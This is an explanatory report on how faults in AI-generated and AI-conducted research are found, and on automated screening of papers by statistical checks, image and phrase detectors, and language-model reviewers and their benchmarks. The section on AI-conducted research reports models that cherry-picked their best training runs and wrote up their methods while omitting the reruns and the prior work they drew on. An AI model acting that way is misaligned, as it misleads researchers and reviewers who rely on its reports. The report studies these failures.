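One study paired each of 390 AI papers with a human paper on a similar problem. Of the AI papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that turns a research idea into a finished paper, and 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a venue for papers by AI. The study's combined measures identified the AI paper in a pair 85.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, an AI-text detector, and 50% for guessing. Two automated reviewers that read the full text did no better than Binoculars.

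These results are less useful for deciding whether a single paper is AI-generated. When Oh and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human papers, the combined score caught 27% of the AI papers. If 100 of 1,000 papers were AI-generated, the score would flag 27 of them and 45 of the 900 human papers, so most of the flagged papers would be human-written. The count of unmentioned sections, tables and figures alone caught 65% of the AI papers.

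These measures are also doubtful evidence about reasoning. The one that best separates AI papers from human ones concerns cross-references, which are largely a matter of presentation. The measure closest to an argument's logic, whether claims have support leading up to them, identified the AI paper in only 58.6% of pairs. Top venues had accepted every human paper in the comparison, but nobody had selected the AI papers to that standard, so some of the difference may be between strong and ordinary papers rather than between human and AI ones.

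Oh and colleagues' own data support this reading. They applied the measures to submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Papers with more slop received lower ratings, and the measures separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year, including the years before chatbots. So the measures track something reviewers care about, but human-written papers have the same weaknesses.

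Authors can also remove the signs without improving the research. When Oh and colleagues gave a model the definitions and asked it to revise papers, it added pointless cross-references throughout one conclusion and deleted four citations along with a repeated sentence. A system that checked each edit against the experiment's records brought the papers much closer to human ones on all six measures. Its edits make the papers clearer and probably easier to check, but they don't change the experiments, so a weak study would look more like a good one.

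### What happens when AI does the research

Finding faults in AI-conducted research usually requires seeing how the system worked. Two teams arranged such access in 2026 and found quite different problems.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol's method, which apparently copied earlier techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

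The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, which were inflated because training results vary by chance. If a method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, even if the method does nothing. Both models recognised this effect in their transcripts, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

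Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up did not mention that method either. Human researchers also pick their best run and play down earlier work. Epoch found these problems in the models' write-ups because it had the transcripts, which readers of published papers seldom get.

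In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent, a model that can plan and carry out a long task with tools. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. One author from each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. The scores were two and one out of six, both of which meant rejection.

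The agent handled the engineering without difficulty. It fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to regenerate every result in the papers. Its research judgement was much worse. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. In one paper, it tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses during the project, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

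Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. It dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference from Epoch's test may come from the task, since Epoch's models had a score to beat and lucky runs could help them beat it. The two tests also used different models, so this is only a guess.

Neither test gives an error rate for AI-conducted research. Epoch used one problem and Kirgis and colleagues used two, although a second model made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their problems. Their reviewers also had their own favoured answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Both tests concerned machine learning, and developers had released stronger models by the time Epoch published. The tests are better evidence of what kinds of fault to look for than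 of how common those faults are now.

Papers by autonomous systems that went through blind review provide even less evidence. Kirgis and colleagues list three manuscripts by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, that were submitted to a 2025 ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold and was withdrawn only because of a prior agreement, so the withdrawal doesn't indicate a fault. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading language-research conference in 2025, but people helped prepare the manuscript.

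An acceptance is weak evidence of quality because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Retraction records can't yet show the quality of AI-conducted papers either, because journals take about two and a half years on average to retract a single paper. Faults in papers from 2026 may not appear in those records until 2028 or later.

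### Which faults leave traces

Sleuths have caught many human fabricators who reused old images, which is easier than making new ones but leaves a visible copy in the published figure. Some faults in AI-produced papers are just as visible, but others leave little or no trace in the paper.

| Fault | What the paper reveals | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A search finds no such work | Nothing more needed |
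| Leftover remarks from a chatbot | The remarks themselves | Nothing more needed |
| Repetition and disconnected sections | Visible, unless someone edits them out | Earlier drafts |
| Conclusion too broad for the tests | An expert may notice | Further tests |
| Known method presented as new | A reader who knows the earlier work may notice | Transcripts of the AI's work |
| Best result chosen from many runs | Often nothing | Logs of every run |
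| One significant result from many tests | Often nothing | A list of all tests, or new data |
| Invented but plausible data | Often nothing | Raw records, or a replication |

The easiest faults to see are also the easiest for authors to remove. Anyone can look up their references before submitting, and Sigurðsson says arXiv's detection tools have a short useful life because AI tools change and users adapt. If the number of fabricated references falls in the next few years, it would not be good evidence that the analyses had improved, because authors could just have started checking their references.

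Fluent writing used to be a weak sign of effort, because writing a clear, well-organised paper took time, but AI makes that sign much less useful. The paper-mill products that sleuths learned to recognise often shared a template, while a language model can word each paper differently and could generate new data for each one. None of the evidence here shows how often anyone does this, and plausible invented data would be the hardest fault to count.

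AI-conducted research is easier to check than human research in one respect, because the system's commands, code and intermediate results, and often its written reasoning, can be recorded automatically. Those records let Epoch find the repeated runs and let Kirgis and colleagues conclude that their agent had been honest about its results. A laboratory seldom has such a complete account of what its members tried. But authors would have to publish these logs with the paper, and many don't yet disclose that they used AI at all.

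## What automatic screening of published papers has found

Software can check far more papers than sleuths can, but it can only find faults that leave a detectable trace. Older tools apply a fixed test, such as whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Newer ones use a language model to read the whole paper and look for almost any kind of mistake. Both make it easy to screen more papers, but someone still has to check what they flag.

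### Recalculating the reported numbers

GRIM tests whether a reported average of whole-number answers is possible. Suppose a paper says that 25 people rated a product from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.47. The 25 ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives 86/25 = 3.44, and 87 gives 87/25 = 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings can average 3.47.

The test works best on small samples. With 25 answers, an average can have only 25 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99, so a made-up average would fail about 75% of the time. With 80 answers it would fail only 20% of the time, and with 100 or more the test can't detect errors in an average reported to two decimal places.

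An average can fail the test even if nobody invented data. If six of the 25 people skipped the question and the paper didn't mention it, the other 19 could have given answers that total 66, for an average of 3.47. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised GRIM, tried it on 260 psychology articles and could apply it to only 71. About half of those contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. That suggests GRIM raises few false alarms, although nine is a small number.

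Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, a number related to the sample size, and a p-value. A program called statcheck recalculates the p-value from the other two. If a paper reports t(38) = 1.90 and p = .03, statcheck calculates p = .065, which is not significant at the usual threshold. The authors might still be right, because .03 is correct for a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The program looks for wording that indicates such a test, but authors don't always include it.

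Michèle Nuijten and her colleagues ran their program statcheck on more than 30,000 psychology articles. Among those with results it could read, half had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and one in eight had a mismatch that might change a conclusion. When they compared the program with checks by hand, it classified at least 96% of results correctly. It can read only results in psychology's standard format, so it can't check most of the scientific literature.

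Both tools detect careless reporting, and sometimes careless fabrication. Someone who invents a whole dataset and analyses it with ordinary software will pass both tests. An AI system that copies its results from its code's output will usually pass too, whether or not the analysis makes sense.

### Searching for duplicated images

Image software such as Imagetwin and Proofig looks for matching regions within a paper's figures, including rotated, flipped or resized ones. Some tools also compare the figures with a large collection of published images.

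The biologist Sholto David tested Imagetwin on hundreds of papers from one toxicology journal that he had already searched by eye. The software worked two to three times as fast as he did. It found nearly all of the 63 suspect papers he had identified and 41 that he had missed.

A match can be legitimate, for example when authors correctly show the same control sample in two figures. The false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on who interprets the output, which is why PubPeer's moderators are wary of it. The software also detects only duplication, so it may find nothing if an image generator makes a new western blot for every experiment.

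### Tortured phrases

The Problematic Paper Screener looks for signs of copied or machine-made text. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, released it in 2021. Its best-known search is for "tortured phrases", which appear when someone uses paraphrasing software to hide plagiarism. The software replaces words with synonyms, even in technical terms, so "amino acid" becomes "amino corrosive".

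The Screener searches about 130 million papers for more than 7,500 such phrases, as the science writer Notman reports in *Chemistry World*. A paper normally needs at least five to go on the public list, because a single odd phrase could be a translation mistake. Sleuths then read the listed papers and post confirmed problems on PubPeer.

In *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac counted 20,066 flagged articles published between 2005 and 2024, about one in 6,500 of the papers the Screener searches. Some of the flagged articles had fewer than five phrases that a person had judged problematic. They acknowledge that some flags may be false or too minor to need a notice, but they don't estimate how many.

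What happens to a flagged paper depends mostly on its publisher. These figures come from IRIT's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, a table that Cabanac's institute updated in September 2026:

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Retracted | Share retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |
| IOP Publishing | 438 | 335 | 76% |
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
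| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |

The 50 publishers with the highest retraction rates have retracted about 9,300 of their more than 26,000 flagged papers, or 35%. That is well above the 21.5% of accused papers on PubPeer for which journals had issued any notice. But not all 9,300 retractions resulted from the Screener's flags. Hindawi's, for example, probably came mostly from its peer-review clean-up. The table also omits some retractions because certain publishers don't report them to Crossref.

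Differences within a single publisher are just as large. Springer Nature has retracted 102 of 106 flagged papers in the journal *Optical and Quantum Electronics*, but only 8 of 724 in the book series *Lecture Notes in Networks and Systems*. This is more likely because nobody has dealt with the book series than because nearly all the flags were right in the journal and wrong in the series.

### From flag to retraction

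*'Cerebral torment'* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers over tortured phrases, including 43 from a materials science series and 29 from a physics series. One paper, published in a 2020 volume and retracted about six years later, used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for smart grids and smart homes. The Screener lists 387 papers from those two series, so Cabanac's group or sleuths who use its list probably flagged the retracted papers.

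IOP Publishing had known about this kind of problem since at least 2022, when it retracted 350 papers from two conference volumes after an anonymous whistleblower and the Screener raised concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). The "savvy lattices" paper remained in print for more than four years after that, although a simple text search could have found it.

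Swart and colleagues examined 324 papers from an IEEE conference on wireless communication, held in Ethiopia in January 2024, and found nonsensical phrases in 260 of them, with an average of 11 in each. By February 2025, IEEE had attached expressions of concern to only 15 papers, which averaged just four such phrases each. By September 2026, IRIT listed 418 flagged papers from the conference and recorded all of them as retracted, although that is more than the total of 324 that Swart and colleagues counted.

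IEEE's latest mass retraction began with a study of social media adverts selling authorship of conference papers. Anna Abalkina, of the Free University of Berlin, and her colleagues collected 4,407 of these adverts, searched for published papers with the same or nearly the same titles as those advertised, and found 2,062 in IEEE proceedings. *创纪录的撤稿* (王, 2026) reports that IEEE has retracted 1,622 of them (79%), including 1,417 in a single batch in late October 2026. Abalkina said she could hardly believe how fast IEEE had reacted. Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* reports IEEE's point that the batch was under 0.06% of its conference publications over six years.

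An advert offering a paper's authorship for sale is probably easier for an editor to act on than a strange phrase in the text, because the editor doesn't need to judge the science and the authors can't easily blame a poor translation.

### When better software removes the trace

Publishers have sometimes taken tortured phrases as evidence of AI writing. A Sage journal retracted a paper in October 2023 and blamed a large language model in the retraction notice. Cabanac objected that the paper was older than ChatGPT. He could reproduce its phrases with Spinbot, a paraphrasing program, but not with GPT models, according to AcademicJobs' *Retraction Correction Reveals Tortured Phrases in Scientific Writing Predate AI Language Models*. Sage corrected the notice in January 2024.

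A plagiarist can therefore avoid the Screener's main test by using a modern language model, which will keep "amino acid" as it is when rewording a stolen paragraph. Newly generated images and simulated data can likewise pass the other fixed rules.

The change is slower than one might expect, though. The papers from the Ethiopian conference were still full of tortured phrases more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Some paper mills evidently see no need to improve their text when conferences accept it as it is.

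Screening rules work for longer when they rely on evidence the author can't change. Rewriting a paper doesn't delete the advert used to sell it, although a paper mill could stop advertising titles in public. Notman reports that the companies that screen new submissions for publishers keep the details of their checks secret to make them harder to evade. This secrecy also stops outsiders from measuring the checks' error rates.

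### A language model reads 2,500 AI papers

A language model can check a paper without a list of known traces. It can follow a derivation, compare a table with the text, or detect a claim that contradicts an earlier definition. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 for such checks on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

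One instance of the model read each paper and listed possible mistakes. A second instance reviewed the list, removed those it classified as false alarms, and marked any that might be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The instructions excluded matters of opinion such as novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments.

The system reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. To measure its precision, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers themselves and confirmed 263 (83.2%). If that rate holds for the rest of the sample, the papers contain an average of about 3.9 real mistakes that the system can find. The system also missed many of the errors that the researchers planted in other papers, so the true number is probably higher.

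Most of the mistakes are trivial. One paper gives the number of training steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which could confuse somebody repeating the work but doesn't affect the conclusion. The human checkers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes, about a third, to be substantive. One was an invalid step in a proof that undermined three of a paper's four main theoretical results. In another case, the checkers built a counterexample to a published theorem.

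A third is probably too high for machine-learning papers in general, because Bianchi and colleagues chose the 60 papers from those in which the system had already flagged something substantive. Only about 27% of all 2,500 papers had such a flag. The line between minor and substantive mistakes is also unclear. The system labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. The human checkers agreed on 62 of those, but also considered 24 mistakes substantive that the system had labelled minor. An editor who looked only at the system's substantive flags would have missed more than a quarter of the mistakes that the checkers considered substantive.

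Many false alarms came from misreading the page. The software that converted one paper to text dropped a square root, and the model then flagged the resulting formula as wrong. The model also misread the indentation of an algorithm and misinterpreted an unusual but properly defined symbol. Better document reading should reduce such errors, and the models available now are much stronger than GPT-5.

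The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices could explain only part of the increase. The increase doesn't prove that authors have become more careless, because papers may have become denser, with more formulas to get wrong.

Each paper cost less than $0.50 to check, or under $1,250 for all 2,500. Brodeur's teams took an average of 13 days per paper, but they reran code and tried other analyses, while this system only read the paper.

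### Mathematics and astrophysics

Mathematics suits automatic screening because a reported error can come with a proof, such as a counterexample. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes one search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples, which were then verified and rated for severity. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking. Another 30% had an error that was simple to fix.

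Only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5%) had a major error. At the earlier rate, about eight would have had one, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had started checking their papers with AI before posting them and fixing the errors they found. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments written by AI, and by then more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI.

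The first explanation means that the papers have improved, and the second that the checker has become less useful. Comparing error rates in papers with and without AI assistance would help show which is right, but only if people also checked both groups by another method.

In a smaller trial, described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) asked AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, in which a co-author had already noticed the same problem. He could verify a specific objection in minutes, whereas confirming that every proof in a paper is correct could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

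A large audit of astrophysics in November 2026 went less well. Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur, used Claude Opus 5.5 and announced 872 major errors from a project that had "audited 50,000" papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of those papers received only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers.

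Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. The first was a claim that galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that the AI's "correct" version relied too much on one calibration that specialists generally avoid. He had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he had co-written one of the papers the audit cited against it.

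Torrey's review covered too few cases to give an error rate for the audit, but it illustrates why astrophysics is harder to screen than mathematics. A theorem with a valid counterexample is false as stated, but whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgement, so an AI model can easily present an ordinary scientific disagreement as an error.

### Disputes over automatic accusations

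The Black Spatula Project is a volunteer effort to find out how well language models detect errors in papers. It is named after a 2024 study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils, which led many people to throw out their spatulas. The study gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, so people's estimated exposure looked close to the safety limit when it was less than a tenth of it.

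According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, the Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025. Checking a paper cost the project, and a similar one called YesNoError, between 15 cents and a few dollars. The Black Spatula system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. The project's founder, Steve Newman, said its biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the alleged errors.

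Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that some researchers worried false alarms would damage reputations. The blogger lennxa replied in *AI Checks Papers for Errors* that a 10% false-alarm rate is a small problem. If software screens 100,000 papers and flags 100 errors, ten of them wrongly, people have to check only the 100 flags instead of every paper.

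That reply works only if flags are rare. At the rate in *To Err Is Human*, 100,000 papers would produce about 466,000 flags, of which around 78,000 would be wrong. The computing would cost less than $50,000, but at ten minutes per flag, an expert would need about 40 years of full-time work to check them all. Checking only the flags marked as substantive would take much less time, but the system mislabels some important mistakes as minor.

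Psychologists had a similar argument over the statcheck comments posted in bulk on PubPeer in 2016. The German Psychological Society complained that the program sometimes made mistakes and that authors found it hard to get wrong comments removed. Supporters replied that the comments only reported whether numbers matched, and that any reader could repeat the calculation.

The supporters' reply is fairly strong for statcheck, whose claims are narrow and easy to check, but much weaker for a post announcing a "major error" in an astrophysics paper, a claim few readers can evaluate. The Screener's practice of having people read flagged papers before posting is a sensible compromise, though it limits posts to the number volunteers can handle. Sending flags privately to authors would protect reputations better, but Brookes's blog data suggest that journals act much less often on private complaints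 than on public ones.

Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record linked to each paper, showing which errors people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them, and whether the authors have fixed them. The record would mark an AI flag as unconfirmed until someone had checked it. He says that in mathematics, journals rarely publish corrections, and many errors are known only to specialists who never write them down.

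## Tests of how well AI finds errors in papers

By screening published papers, researchers can learn how many of a program's flags are right, but they can't easily learn how many errors it missed, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary paper. To measure recall, they need papers with known errors, which they get in two ways.

One way to test how well AI finds errors in papers is to plant errors in sound ones. The researchers then know exactly what a checker should find, and they can plant as many errors of each kind as they like. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones real authors make. The other way is to collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. Those errors are real but scarce, and somebody had to notice each one first, so researchers learn little from them about errors that nobody has noticed.

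Both designs make false alarms hard to identify. If a checker reports a problem that isn't on the list of known errors, it may have invented the problem or found a real one.

### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. They came from a list of 62 kinds of error, ranging from faulty statistics to causal claims that the study couldn't support. The models quickly found the first set of errors, so Litvak made them subtler, often by deleting something the reader needed. For example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required, and the sentence in another paper explaining how its main outcome was calculated.

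Litvak then ran the papers through nine set-ups of general AI models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, between March and June 2026. A language model judged whether each comment matched a planted error. These are some of the results:

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
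| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The test used only 100 errors, so differences of a few points mean little, and developers have since released stronger models. But 71 may be close to the right figure for models of that generation. Litvak reports that a University of Chicago group planted errors in papers from eight arXiv subject areas, and that its best set-up found 71.6% of them.

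Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. If one comment matched each error, the other 441 could all be real problems in the original papers or all be mistakes by the model, so its precision could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Systems that made more comments also tended to catch more errors, so part of a high score may come from commenting on nearly everything. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83% of the flags they checked in machine-learning papers, but they tested a different system, which had a second step to remove false alarms.

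Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors and the matching, and did not give the papers to human reviewers, so the test can't show whether a careful psychologist would do better or worse than 71.

### How far the misses overlap

Together the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the general models alone caught 91, both well above 71. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models.

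The models still miss many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of an error escaping all eleven would have been the product of their miss rates, or about 0.00015. On average, far less than one error in 100 would have escaped, but seven did. Adding more models of the same sort may therefore catch few of the remaining errors, even if each new model looks quite accurate on its own.

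Refine.ink found the most errors that the best single model had missed. It was strong on study design, statistics and internal consistency, but weak on causal inference and incomplete reporting. It cost nearly $9 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5, so it makes more sense as a second check on an important paper than for screening thousands.

Pooling the systems' comments also leaves more of them to check. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, which software could merge, but someone would still have to decide which of the rest were right.

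### The omission problem

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and a sentence confirming that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

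A checker can compare a false statement with the rest of the paper, but it can notice a missing statement only if it knows what the paper should contain. Litvak points to an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of the document, whereas a reader of a published paper has only one.

This matters for AI-produced research because some of its worst faults are omissions, such as failing to report repeated runs or extra statistical tests.

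A checklist would be a partial remedy. Software could check whether each paper states that the authors reported all their measures, how many analyses they ran, and where they registered their plan. Many papers by honest authors would fail because journals haven't always required these statements, so a missing statement would be a reason to ask the authors about it, but seldom a reason to accuse them. The checklist also wouldn't catch false statements.

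### Errors that authors had admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, the best-known test with real errors. SPOT uses papers withdrawn from arXiv or criticised on PubPeer, and includes only those whose authors had admitted an error that a reader could see in the paper itself. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors, including 37 in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures and 18 mismatches between numbers. The papers' authors had corrected 59 of the errors, and the other 32 had led to retractions.

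The results are now dated. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Most of the other nine models found fewer than 7%. The models rarely found the same errors again over eight runs. o3 found about 18% of the errors in a single try and about 38% in four tries. Litvak's newer models gained nothing from repeated runs, which may mean that models have become more consistent.

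Different models again missed different kinds of errors. Within four tries, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the errors in equations.

Son and colleagues counted every reported error that wasn't on their list as a false alarm. To check whether this miscounted many real errors, they asked experts to review the models' reports on a few papers. The experts found only one real error that wasn't on the list, a wrong unit. Most of the other unlisted reports came from misunderstandings. In a chemistry paper, for example, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture. In a mathematics paper with a fatal gap, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only the one section that the gap didn't affect.

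### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

A year later, Google researchers reused part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into overlapping segments and uses more computing on the difficult ones. Review agents check each segment with access to the whole paper. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses web search to catch invented papers or theorems.

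They designed it this way because simply running a model many times produces too many false alarms. If a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one, a person would have to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find the critical one once, on average.

The team tested the system on 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs:

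| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| Best result in the original SPOT test | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run | 55.2% |
| Paper Assistant Tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% |

The last two rows are a fair comparison because they use the same model, papers and grading. Gemini found 16 of the 29 errors on its own and 26 as part of the tool. In a paper on Banach spaces, a single run of Gemini accepted a false claim, while the tool produced a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. Because the test included only 29 errors, the tool's true detection rate on papers like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

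The first row makes progress look faster than it was. The 21.1% is o3's score on all 91 errors. o3 found none of the duplicated figures but did much better on equations. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error, and one of the researchers checked each grade. They acknowledge that their figures aren't directly comparable with SPOT's.

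The subset is also limited to mathematical arguments, with no duplicated images, mislabelled chemicals or flawed experiments. The 89.7% result is good for such arguments and fits the evidence that AI can find errors in published theorems, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate in papers on medical trials.

The test measures only recall, but a survey of authors gives a rough idea of precision. Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors submitting to two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Over 90% of the authors who answered the survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. A recurring complaint was that the tool called a correct proof incorrect.

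An author can tolerate that, because they know the paper and can dismiss a bad objection quickly. An editor or outside reader would need much longer. The survey also found that 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents had theoretical gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Those figures may be overestimates, since authors the tool had helped were perhaps more likely to reply.

### Planting errors by machine

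Confirmed errors are slow to collect, so two other teams had language models plant errors in large numbers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started with papers accepted at ICML in 2025. A model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. In a fresh session, the same model then tried to find the error, and the team discarded any it found. About 5% of the errors planted by GPT-5 passed all the filters. The final set has 713 papers with one error each. People checked 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid.

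A checker had to quote up to ten passages, with the most serious problem first. The team scored the location by comparing each quotation with the passages affected by the error:

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one text into the other ÷ words in the longer text)

If the faulty sentence has 20 words and the checker quotes 16 of them in order, it takes four changes to turn the quotation into the full sentence, so the similarity is 0.8. A quotation counted as a hit if its similarity was above 0.5 or if a language model matched it to the faulty passage. This scoring matched human judgments in 246 of 253 cases, but it tests only the location, so a checker that quoted the right sentence and gave the wrong reason would still get credit.

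GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten quotations but only 9.0% with one. The scores are low partly because the filtering removed errors that models find easily. The drop from ten quotations to one is more informative, because it shows that even when GPT-5 found the error, it usually ranked something else as more serious. An editor who read only its first complaint would therefore miss most of the errors it had found.

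Xi and colleagues had enough errors to compare three types: wrong assumptions, faulty algorithms or proofs, and incomplete analysis. GPT-5 ranked first on all three. GPT-5 planted 2,186 valid errors in how authors had implemented their methods, but the first filter for easy errors removed all but 96 of them. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the harder types.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) planted 10 to 20 errors in each of 220 machine-learning papers and kept more than ten per paper after quality checks. To score a model's findings, another model judged whether each one described the same problem as a planted error, which makes the scoring closer to what an editor needs. On a subset of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single quick pass, the highest share of any model tested.

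Tu and colleagues also reported results by type of error. These are GPT-5's results on errors that GPT-5 had planted, first in a quick pass and then in a slower mode with a plan, specialist agents and optional web search:

| Type of error | Quick pass | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated language | 45% | 64% |
| Distorted or overstated claims | 59% | 62% |
| Missing ethical disclosures | 61% | 89% |
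| Statements that don't fit the context | 65% | 76% |
| Fabricated references | 65% | 93% |
| Manipulated evidence | 69% | 78% |
| Flawed experimental protocol | 76% | 86% |
| Faulty logic in the method | 78% | 89% |

Extra work helped most with missing disclosures and fabricated references, probably because the slow mode could look up the references. It hardly helped with overstated claims, which may not contradict anything else in the paper. The pattern varied by model, and in a quick pass Claude Sonnet 4.5 found exaggerated language more often than it found the average error.

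The high score for missing disclosures seems to conflict with Litvak's seven omissions. This may be because Tu and colleagues planted errors by replacing one piece of text with another, while Litvak often just deleted a passage. A checker can question a suspicious statement more easily than it can notice a missing one. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a false statement about the computers used seems to have replaced an acknowledgement of free computing time. Machine-learning papers may also have more standard disclosures, which would make a missing one easier for a model to detect.

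### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

On PaperAudit-Bench, GPT-5's recall depended heavily on which model had planted the errors. In a quick pass, it found 72% of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 37% of those planted by GLM-4.6. This is a good reason to doubt recall rates measured on planted errors, because nobody knows whether either model's errors resemble those that human researchers make.

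A planted error may also be easier to find because it conflicts with the rest of the paper, since someone who changes one number usually leaves the surrounding text alone. A real author who misunderstands a method may repeat the mistake in the introduction, the code and the conclusion, which leaves the paper consistent. But FLAWS is probably harder than ordinary checking because its filters removed many easy errors.

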